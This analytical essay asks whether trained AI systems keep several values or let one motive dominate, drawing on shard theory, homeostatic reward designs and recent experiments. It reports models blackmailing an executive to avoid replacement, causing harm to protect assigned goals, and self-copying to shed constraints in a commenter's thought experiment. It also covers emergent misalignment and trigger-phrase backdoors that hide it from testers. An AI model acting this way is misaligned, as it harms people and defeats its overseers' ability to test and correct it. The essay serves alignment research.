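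In a discussion with readers of his essay, Herd said he would expect some goals to change as people became more intelligent and self-aware. Many people already give up eating whatever tastes best when they see it conflicts with living a long and happy life. He described most such changes as changes in subgoals, while the central goal of being happy remains. But on this account, people had a single central goal from the start. Whether people seem to have many values or one depends partly on whether friendship and music are counted as separate values or as two routes to happiness.

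One reader objected that a person who gets five hours of sleep instead of eight may stop wanting to help anyone. Herd agreed that biology can have this effect, and mentioned a friend who got divorced after treatment for sleep apnoea. The friend said that he and his wife had both been sad and angry when they married, and that he no longer was. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the balance among a person's motives depends partly on the state of the body and can shift without any reflection.

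People have only weak powers of self-modification. A respondent in the 2022 thread under *Shard Theory* guessed that people with more control over their own minds might keep only one part of their values, but probably wouldn't. Nobody has tested this, and the closest human cases involve partial control. A patient who asks to stop a drug that makes them gamble removes one motive and keeps the others, which is mild evidence for the guess. But because the patient is only removing a craving they don't want, they don't have to choose among the values they endorse.

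Pope suggested to Filan that limited computing power might also keep an agent's values plural. He used to think that shards would eventually make every trade and contract that benefited them, and so come to act like one utility function. He now thinks this would take far too much computation. Shards' values concern different situations, so a fair contract requires forecasting all the situations the agent might meet. If situations differ in *n* yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ of them, and a thousand times as much computing power lets the agent consider only about ten more features.

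On this view, greater intelligence would not make a perfect merger possible, but an agent could settle for a rough one. Just as a couple can merge their finances without predicting every purchase, an agent could give one shard final authority without working out what the others would lose in every case.

### What a trained agent lacks

The third premise is true only if the conditions that preserve several motives in animals also hold for AI systems. Much of current practice lacks some of those conditions, and the effects of their absence would vary.

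Animals have many innate rewards. A commenter on *Shard Theory* pointed out that people have no single primary reinforcer. Sugar is rewarding, as are salt when the body is short of sodium and water when it is dehydrated. The commenter contrasted this with typical reinforcement learning agents, which designers tune towards a fairly narrow goal, and found it unsurprising that such agents sometimes pursue that goal too far. An agent with only one reward can still acquire several shards, as the cheese-seeking maze agent did, but there is no guarantee that all of them will continue to be reinforced. One shard is more likely to crowd out the others as training goes on and the tasks become more alike. A general-purpose language model encounters a much wider range of situations than a maze agent, so it may be less vulnerable even if every reward reaches it as a single number.

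Humans and animals also experience satiation. Without it, an agent is more likely to concentrate on one activity, because the most rewarding activity is as rewarding in the tenth hour as in the first. Pope told Filan that people tend to stop caring about getting more of the same thing once they have a lot of it, and he credited this insight to shard theory together with his intuitions about neural networks. Shard theory alone doesn't imply satiation, because a computation activated by a trigger can influence behaviour just as strongly every time.

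An animal also has a body to maintain, so its neglected needs grow until it attends to them or dies. In a system with no such needs, a neglected motive might stay neglected, so an imbalance should last longer, whatever started it. But bodily needs can also cause imbalance. A starving animal stops mating and fighting so that it can look for food, and an AI system that can't starve has no equivalent emergency unless its developers create one.

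Herd noted in 2023 that the deep networks of the time did not keep learning after deployment. If a system's parameters never change after training, reinforcement can't crowd out any more of its motives, though its behaviour can still shift with what it reads or remembers. A system that keeps learning could drift toward or away from a single dominant motive, depending on the rewards it still receives. Herd considered giving a mature AI the kind of lifelong reward that may keep people helpful, but warned that the AI might fill the universe with simulations of happy people.

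Pope told Filan that social feedback also shapes which of our motives we endorse, because we tell one another which preferences we would like each other to have. For example, people usually criticize someone who drops their friends for work. Developers who rate an AI system's answers and users who complain apply similar pressure. But people influence one another partly because each needs the others' cooperation. An AI system that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would lose that reason to restrain a dominant motive. It would also lose a reason to present its morality as simple and consistent, so it is hard to predict whether it would keep more or fewer values.

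Finally, people have little power to edit themselves. Byrnes adds that they can't access their own innate reward circuits and mostly don't try to keep their values from drifting. An AI system's parameters are stored as numbers that software can change, so an agent with access to them would face fewer obstacles. Depending on what it wanted when it gained this power, it could remove motives that people would be stuck with or preserve a balance of motives far better than people can. Byrnes describes a scenario from shard theory in which developers give an AI the values they want, then hand it control of its own rewards, which it uses to keep those values.

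### Copying the process that forms human values

Pope thinks that developers should try to reproduce some of these conditions. He told Filan that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by a process as close as possible to the human one. He compares this to copying a classical painting. A photograph reproduces the colour of each point more accurately than a painter could, but if the brushwork or the smell of the paint later turns out to matter, the photograph will have missed it, while a second painting will have captured some of it. Since we don't know everything that matters about human values, Pope would rather copy the process that forms them than try to specify them directly.

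Filan objected that measurement and engineering can offer finer control, and asked why developers shouldn't design a method for aligning an AI to any goal they chose. Pope doubted that such a method exists. Deep learning is the only approach that has produced capable systems, and he thinks it already resembles how the brain learns. Both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, then use a smaller amount of reward to direct what they have learned. He cited researchers who mixed human preferences into a language model's training from the start instead of adding them at the end, which made the training more like that of a brain, which receives rewards throughout life.

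Pope argued that the way people form values is robust, pointing out that blind people and people who have had only one brain hemisphere since soon after birth have much the same values as everyone else. Evolution can hardly have prepared the brain for either condition, so this is good evidence that values survive large changes in what a person perceives and in how much brain they have. But blind people still get hungry, enjoy company and grow up among other people, so their case doesn't show what would happen to a learner with different rewards. Rewards are the larger difference between people and AI systems.

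Pope doesn't claim that the process guarantees good values. He told Filan that because some people are evil, any theory that ruled out evil would be wrong about people. He takes from shard theory only that predictive learning combined with reinforcement can produce real values, and he bases the rest of his optimism on how neural networks have behaved in practice.

### Possible, or to be expected?

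Humans show that an agent can stably hold several values, at least over one lifetime. The claim that most trained agents would keep several values by default is much stronger. One obstacle to inferring this from animals is that we see only the ones that evolution kept. Suppose nine out of ten ways of arranging an animal's rewards produced creatures that did nothing but drink. Those creatures would starve, and a biologist would find balanced motives in every living species, even though balance was rare among the possible designs. Developers also discard systems that fail, but an AI system with one dominant motive could do its job very well without failing in any way they would notice.

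Agreement between mice, rats and people adds less evidence than it seems to, because their brains share a common plan. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* said the core vertebrate arrangement is at least 500 million years old. Fruit flies are more distantly related and have very different brains, but they too descend from animals that had to eat, drink and mate.

Pope predicts that AI systems will normally have several goals. He told Filan that people and AI models move from one goal to another as their circumstances and thoughts change, rather than having fixed goals. He thinks it might be possible to build a system that pursued the same thing in every context, but that nobody would find it useful. An essay from May 2023 similarly predicted in its title that advanced AI systems would not be "fanatical maximisers" unless fanatical people trained them.

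However, Pope's own example shows how such a system could arise. Developers had trained a language model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and it began to steer every conversation towards a wedding party. When it could not, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding. Pope argued that this made the model useless, and that useful systems need mental flexibility. Filan replied that turning every conversation to weddings also takes flexibility, since each conversation is a different problem.

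That reply seems right. An agent can be flexible about means while always pursuing the same end, just as a chess program handles a huge variety of positions with a single aim. Users were protected from the wedding model because its fixation was obvious and its developers wanted something else. This gives developers a reason to train for a plurality of values, but it doesn't show that plurality would appear if they stopped checking for it.

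### Giving an AI a sense of "enough"

If plurality isn't guaranteed, developers might design for it. Roland Pihlakas proposes one way to do this in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. He would give an AI several objectives, each with a target level, and penalise it for overshooting a target as well as for falling short. In its simplest form, the agent maximises

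U = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

where xᵢ is the current level of quantity i, xᵢ* is its target, and wᵢ is its weight. Apart from the weights, this is the squared version of Keramati and Gutkin's drive with the sign reversed. Some objectives, such as saving money, have no natural upper limit, and for these Pihlakas would use diminishing returns instead of a target.

He expects such an agent to do its task and then stop. If its task is to make 100 paperclips, making a 101st worsens the result. Squaring penalises one large shortfall more than several small ones, so the agent also has a reason to turn to whatever it has neglected. For example, making twice as much food doesn't compensate for having no water.

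A target doesn't by itself limit effort, though, because the agent may never be certain that it has reached it. Suppose it has made its 100 paperclips, wants to keep them, and sees a 1% chance that someone will steal them all. With a weight of 1, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 100² = 100. If each round of guarding halves the risk, the first round reduces this penalty by 50, the second by 25, and every further round by a smaller amount. The agent stops when another round would harm its other objectives more than it helps. If each round drains its battery by another 3 units below the target, the first adds a penalty of 9 and the second adds a further 27, so the agent stops after one round because 27 is more than the 25 it would gain from the second.

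A commenter on Pihlakas's essay described how an agent could get around its dislike of effort. In the commenter's example, an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips and finds every effort slightly unpleasant, so it won't build a fortress to protect them. But it can rent a server, copy its own code there, and delete the part that makes effort unpleasant. The copy then works tirelessly to make the paperclips more secure. The commenter argued that adding other objectives doesn't help, because the original can pursue those while the copy builds the fortress.

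Pihlakas answered that making such a copy has a downside for the original agent, which would be responsible for whatever the copy did. He said a properly built copy would also have several objectives and would stop improving the walls once they were good enough. He added that someone who orders 100 paperclips usually wants to take them away, not have them guarded forever. These are sensible requirements for a designer to set, but they restrain the agent only if it already cares about being responsible or about what its copy does to everything else. The commenter was worried about harms that none of the agent's objectives covers.

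Pihlakas also expects homeostatic agents to accept correction more readily, because they assume their targets may change and, once satisfied, have little reason to resist. This doesn't follow from the formula, because an agent that judges the future by its present targets has a reason to stop anyone from changing them, just as a person who is comfortable at 20 degrees will object to a plan to heat the house to 35. Pihlakas acknowledges that the details of handling changing targets still need to be worked out and tested.

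An agent that always attended to its largest deficit might run back and forth between food and water and get too little of both, so it needs some rule for staying with one task and letting one motive take over for a while. Mice seem to have such a rule, since they eat or drink in long bouts.

The other difficulty arises when the agent can barely move toward a target. Suppose the household robot's owner is grieving, and her company level is 100 units below its target. An hour of conversation raises it by only 0.1, but this reduces the squared penalty by about 20. The kitchen is 5 units too dirty, and an hour of cleaning would reduce that to 4 and the penalty by 9. The robot will talk for about 550 hours before it starts cleaning, unless the mess gets worse in the meantime. Homeostasis can therefore produce the same one-sided allocation it is supposed to prevent. Pihlakas accepts that an agent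 must sometimes abandon a hopeless objective, but a rule for abandoning objectives could also lead it to abandon one its developers wanted it to keep.

Describing targets to an existing model isn't enough either, since the language models in Pihlakas's BioBlue tests often balanced their objectives at first and later maximised only one. Another commenter suggested changing the training itself by giving a model five quite different tasks at once, instead of a single maths problem, and letting it divide its time among them. It might then learn to leave a task once it had done enough. This would take few resources to try. However, a model could learn to divide its time well because that maximises its total score, and still pursue a task to the end when it had only one.

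## What language models do when their values or objectives conflict

A language model can have several objectives because its instructions list them or because training left it with several values. Only the second kind bears directly on shards, which are learned. Suppose someone tapes a note to the household robot's charging dock with instructions to water the plants and feed the cat. If the robot waters the plants all day and forgets the cat, we learn something about how it follows notes but little about whether tidying has crowded out companionship, because both tasks depend on the same learned tendency to follow notes. Removing the note would also remove the tasks but not the shards.

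Conflicts between learned values can't be completely separated from conflicts between assigned objectives. A model uses habits from training to handle its assigned objectives, so if it fails to balance them, the reason might be a learned bias towards pursuing one thing at a time.

### Holding two targets at once

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, looked for such a bias in Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. They ran each model ten times in each of four simple text simulations, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the current numbers, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with a whole number for each objective.

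In the easiest task, the model had to keep one internal level near a target. In the second, it had to keep two independent levels near 100. Random changes pushed the levels up and down, and the model could raise a level by consuming something but could only wait for a level to fall. In the third task, the model could divide up to ten units per step between two stockpiles, and each unit was worth less the larger its stockpile already was. In the fourth, it harvested potatoes, which grew back faster if it left more of them.

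With one target, both models did well and waited when the level was too high. With two targets, they often behaved sensibly for dozens of steps and then drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to overshoot on the second objective around step 42 and ended more than 200 above the target. In another, it consumed 15 units, then 20, and kept adding five, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 at a time. That level finished almost 11,000 above a target of 100.

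The stockpiles became just as lopsided. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with roughly even splits, then raised the first stockpile's share one unit at a time from five to all ten. It gave the second nothing for the last 90 steps, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. If the rewards were logarithmic, adding a unit to the second stockpile would by then have been worth about seven times as much as adding one to the first. Results improved when the instructions hinted that balance was beneficial, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini still cut the first stockpile's share from five units to zero within six steps and kept it there.

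Pihlakas and Kuriakose published annotated examples of failure and chose not to report aggregate scores, so the examples show that the failure happens but not how often. Some runs went well for all 100 steps. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that models usually do not recover once they flip, and that either objective could dominate, depending on the run. The models therefore probably had no strong prior preference for either one.

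### Maximising or repeating?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser, but they also consider that the model may just be continuing a pattern. Language models are trained to continue text, and after thirty steps much of the model's context consists of its own earlier numbers.

The published runs fit this explanation well. They include counting sequences such as 5, 6, 7, 8 and 15, 20, 25. In the potato task, GPT-4o mini began harvesting 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 at step 34 and was still doing so at step 100, even though the stock had reached its limit and it could have taken more, as a maximiser would have.

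Some of the runs also seem to show less of a loss of an objective than their description suggests. In all three published runs where GPT-4o mini overshot the second target, it kept maintaining the first. Near the end of the most extreme run, the first level fell to six below its target, and the model's next reply added exactly six to that level and nothing to the other. The first objective was still affecting behaviour, but the model had stopped keeping to the upper limit on the second. The stockpile runs are better examples of neglect, because one objective received nothing for about nine-tenths of the run.

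In a later abstract for *BioBlue*, the researchers favour repetition as the cause of the runaway behaviour. Repetition alone doesn't explain why this happened only with several objectives, while the models managed a single target well, and the researchers leave that question open. They also suggest that the behaviour may arise because developers train models on a plain weighted sum of rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A plain sum can favour putting everything into one term, as it did for the robot with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. However, nothing in the experiments links how developers weighted those rewards to what the models did with potatoes. A simpler test would be to delete the history, since a model can solve these tasks from the current numbers. If the drift stopped, repetition would be the likely cause.

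Whatever the cause, the models favored one assigned objective at the expense of another. This can't be one objective crowding out another through training, because the models' parameters stayed fixed during each run and every new run started afresh. Both models are also far behind current ones, which may be better or worse at balancing objectives.

### An assigned goal against a learned reluctance

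In other safety tests, models with an assigned goal have blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. In these cases, an objective from the prompt conflicts with the reluctance to cause harm that training was supposed to instil. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied this trade-off in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, in which the model could cause the harm to preserve its goal or refuse and let the goal be lost.

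They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms. From its answers they gave each goal a score G for importance and each harm a score H for severity. They then tried to predict how the model would resolve the conflicts using

d = α + b·G − c·H

where d is the log-odds that the model chooses harm, and α, b and c are constants fitted to the data. For illustration, set α to 0 and the other two constants to 1. A goal with importance 1 and a harm with severity 2 give d = −1, or a 27% chance of harm. Raising the goal's importance to 3 gives d = 1, or a 73% chance.

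With just those three constants, the formula explained 56% of the variation among conflicts that Jaipersaud and Creager had not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. Allowing a goal's effect to depend on the harm it was paired with raised the 56% only to 59%. So importance and severity both influenced the model's choices, and neither eliminated the other's effect.

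A smooth trade-off can still produce extreme behaviour, as it did for the hunger striker. When Jaipersaud and Creager had the model choose an option and then act on its choice, it acted harmfully nearly every time in 135 of the 252 conflicts and almost never in 62. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after an answer in favour of harm, compared with 3% after a refusal, even when the researchers had inserted the answer.

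They then placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional settings and varied how the model met them:

| Setting | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| Short story, choose one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Same story, describe the next action | 47.8% |
| Same story, act by calling a software tool | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with the messages open but the option left to infer | 25.4% |
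| Mailbox, with the messages left to find | 2.8% |

The last figure is low mostly because the model seldom got as far as choosing whether to commit the harm, so it doesn't by itself show that reluctance to harm usually prevailed once the setting became realistic. In 84% of those runs, the model neither committed the harm nor refused to. Roughly one in six of the remaining runs was harmful.

These results concern which value controls the model's behavior at a given moment. With the same parameters and the same story, the assigned goal prevailed in about half of the cases when the model wrote a sentence and in about three-quarters when it called a tool. The results don't establish whether further training on assigned goals would erode the reluctance to harm, and since they come from a single model, they can't show how common this balance is.

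### Do consistent preferences point to a single value?

The scores for goals and harms, placed on a single scale, predicted the direction of 99% of the model's choices between goals and 98% of its choices between harms. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had applied a similar method to a much wider range of outcomes and models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger and more capable models gave answers that fitted a utility function better and contained fewer circular preferences.

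This is evidence on whether real systems become more consistent as they become more capable, which the coherence theorems leave open. Mazeika and colleagues also found preferences that apparently nobody had intended. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued lives in some countries far more than lives in others.

Critics doubt that the answers reveal stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' stated preferences are sensitive to details of how researchers ask, including the required answer format. Forced choices also hide the preferential gaps that Thornley described. Someone forced to choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album will name one, so an experimenter who records only the choice will see a complete ranking even if the person doesn't have one.

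Even perfectly consistent preferences would not show that one value dominates, because a utility function can include many values. To tell whether a model's preferences depend only on honesty or also on kindness, a researcher has to hold honesty fixed, vary kindness and see whether the model ranks the options differently.

Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment comes close to this. Their model consistently ranked goals against each other and harms against each other, and both rankings still affected its choices when a goal conflicted with a harm. Growing coherence in larger models could mean that many values are settling into stable exchange rates, or that one is displacing the rest. A utility function would fit equally well in either case, so good fit alone doesn't test for dominance in any of the four senses.

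### Ten values in ten models

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on trained values. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. They first gave each model a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which covers Schwartz's ten values, and then posed dilemmas between values on opposite sides of the circle in which Schwartz arranges them. In one dilemma, power conflicts with universalism because an upstream country plans a large project that would secure its dominance over the region but devastate ecosystems downstream.

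GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed a given value. Its scores agreed with those of three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

When they had to choose between values, all ten models gave relatively more importance to benevolence and tradition than they had in the questionnaire, and eight gave more to self-direction. Nine gave less to conformity and power, and eight gave less to universalism. Conformity fell by an average of 0.99 points on a scale from 1 to 6. A model that endorses equal concern for everyone in the abstract may therefore favour the people close at hand when it has to choose, as people often do.

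As in the human surveys, part of the rise or fall in an individual value could come from scoring each value relative to the average of all ten. Benevolence also conflicted with another value in only six of the 36 scenarios, and other scenarios might have given it a different result.

The priorities changed again when the prompt warned that delay would cause systemic failure and ruled out any compromise. In all ten models, security rose in priority and hedonism fell. Tradition, which had risen in every model when the dilemmas became concrete, fell in nine. The value that prevails in one setting therefore does not reliably predict which would prevail in another.

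A prompt could even make almost any value dominant. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to reason as a person governed by one supreme principle, and named each of the ten values in turn. The named value ranked first in all 20 cases. Hedonism, for example, went from last place to first in GPT-5.2. The prompt controlled the ranking almost completely while it was in effect, but a model that plays a hedonist for one answer has not acquired a hedonist's motives.

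However, the models did not follow every suggestion equally. When the prompt invited criticism of a value, all ten models still gave self-direction and universalism a neutral or favourable assessment on average, but their assessments of six others, including achievement and tradition, became negative. When the prompt invited praise for power or conformity, the average assessment was still slightly negative. Some of what the models learned in training evidently still influenced their answers when the prompt pushed the other way.

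The sample includes four pairs of successive models from the same developer. If developers' training were narrowing their models' values, newer models might respond to fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a model expressed each value more when arguing for that value's side, and less when arguing for the other side, than it did under a neutral prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for all ten values, compared with nine for the older GPT-5.2, and Qwen3.7-Max did so for all ten, compared with eight for the older Qwen3-Max. DeepSeek's newer model also did so for more values than its predecessor, but the newer Doubao model, a "Lite" version, did so for only seven, compared with ten for the older one. Overall, these results show no sign of narrowing, but they are weak evidence because a model can argue for a value on request without being influenced by it otherwise.

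In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2026), Liu, Ghate and colleagues built ConflictScope, a system in which one language model writes scenarios where two chosen values conflict. The researchers then rank the values by how other models respond. When models wrote free responses instead of picking from a list, they gave less weight to protective values such as harmlessness and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy. This fits the findings described above that self-direction gained in most of Zhang and colleagues' models when the choices became concrete, and that Jaipersaud and Creager's model chose harm more often when it described an action than when it picked a label. Multiple-choice tests may therefore overstate the weight a model gives to protective values in practice.

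Each of these dilemmas sets two values against each other once, so one usually has to lose. The result is evidence of which value controls the model's choice at that moment, but it can't show how the model would divide its effort among ten values over a month of work. It also doesn't show that the losing value has weakened. A researcher could investigate that by looking for the value inside the network.

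### A shared axis inside the network

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested which values prevail in five open models of modest size from three families. They wrote 379 requests that each put two values in tension, covering 16 pairs drawn from ten values. For example, a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two values, and the difference between the scores showed which value the response favored.

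For each pair of values, Che and Wu looked for a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that predicted which value would win. They then asked whether the pairs share a common axis. In the simplest version, each value gets one number, called its loading, and the difference between two values' loadings predicts how the activations will reflect a conflict between those values.

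As an invented example, suppose that helpfulness has a loading of −1, harmlessness 0.6 and privacy 0.4. Harmlessness is then 1.6 above helpfulness, and privacy is 1.4 above it. A researcher who knew only those two gaps could infer that harmlessness is 0.2 above privacy without having seen the two conflict.

This worked moderately well when Che and Wu left out one pair at a time and predicted its outcomes from the others. Given one response that violated the stated priority and one that didn't, their method ranked the two correctly 69% to 81% of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy and worse when both were protective, such as honesty and privacy. Judging by the invented example, this may be because protective values have similar loadings, so a little noise can reverse the small gap between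 them. With fewer pairs to learn from, the method put honesty and fairness on the wrong side of privacy.

The shared axis runs from doing what the user asks to holding back to protect something, so it is a contrast rather than one dominant value. The maze agent that collected coloured keys had a similar arrangement, with largely the same channels responding to every target at different levels. The result makes it harder to count a model's values. A model that talks about ten values might decide most conflicts with something closer to two broad tendencies, and a researcher who counted ten shards would then be counting the values the model names, not the tendencies that decide what it does.

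Che and Wu also intervened on the axis in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, holding the activations at a high or a low position along a direction inferred from other pairs of values. This moved the balance between the two values by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. A direction learned from the pair's own conflicts moved it by 59.0 points, and a random direction by 3.2.

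This bears on crowding out more directly than the dilemmas do. In effect, the researchers removed the winning value's advantage to see whether the losing value could still steer the response. On average, it could in all eight pairs they tried. But pushing the activations harder made the text less coherent, and the intervention may produce cautious language without reviving any lasting motive for caution.

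### What happens when training changes?

All the models so far had finished training when the researchers tested them. Testing for crowding out properly means training a model again.

Reddy and Liu (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution*, trained copies of a very small model on conflicts generated by ConflictScope. One copy learned only from a single reward score for each answer. Others first imitated good answers, in some cases with written reasoning, before learning from rewards. After training, small changes to the reward-only copy's parameters increased its error steeply. Its sharpest curvature was about 4,084, compared with 1,403 for the copy that first imitated answers without reasoning and 1,218, the lowest, for the copy that learned to weigh the values broadly, narrow its options and then decide. That last copy also did best on three tests of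 moral judgement and safety.

Reddy and Liu conclude that single scores are poorly suited to resolving conflicts between values. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conflict, because imitation might have had the same smoothing effect on any task. They measured how stable and accurate the copies were, which doesn't show whether one value had faded in the reward-only copy.

A better-known series of experiments shows that a small amount of training can change many values together. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics, but the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans, or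 gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to the same questions.

The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this, since the broad change disappeared when the researchers altered the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. Training seems to have reinforced traits of an assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and those traits then affected answers on other subjects.

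In a follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found that a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters helped control the behaviour.

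These results fit poorly with the simple picture in which rewards in the kitchen leave the robot's behaviour beside the armchair unchanged. They also don't fit the usual argument for crowding out, because honesty, concern for users and acceptance of human control all weakened together, even though they never conflicted in the training examples. If several values depend on a shared character, having many of them gives less protection than if they were independent.

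Betley and colleagues trained another version to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. That version was broadly misaligned when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise. The phrase acts much like a shard's trigger, except that it controls a whole cluster of motives. A test could miss the change completely, since the original values would appear intact to a researcher who didn't know the phrase.

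The old values had not disappeared in the version without a trigger phrase either, since most of its answers to the selected questions were still acceptable. The OpenAI researchers also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour. This quick recovery suggests that the narrow training had suppressed the earlier values without erasing them, much as the rats that kept choosing company still wanted methamphetamine. But a model trained on a lot of text about decent behaviour might also relearn it quickly from scratch. Giving the same examples to a version that had never had assistant training would help distinguish these explanations. If that version improved much less, the misaligned model had probably kept its old values.
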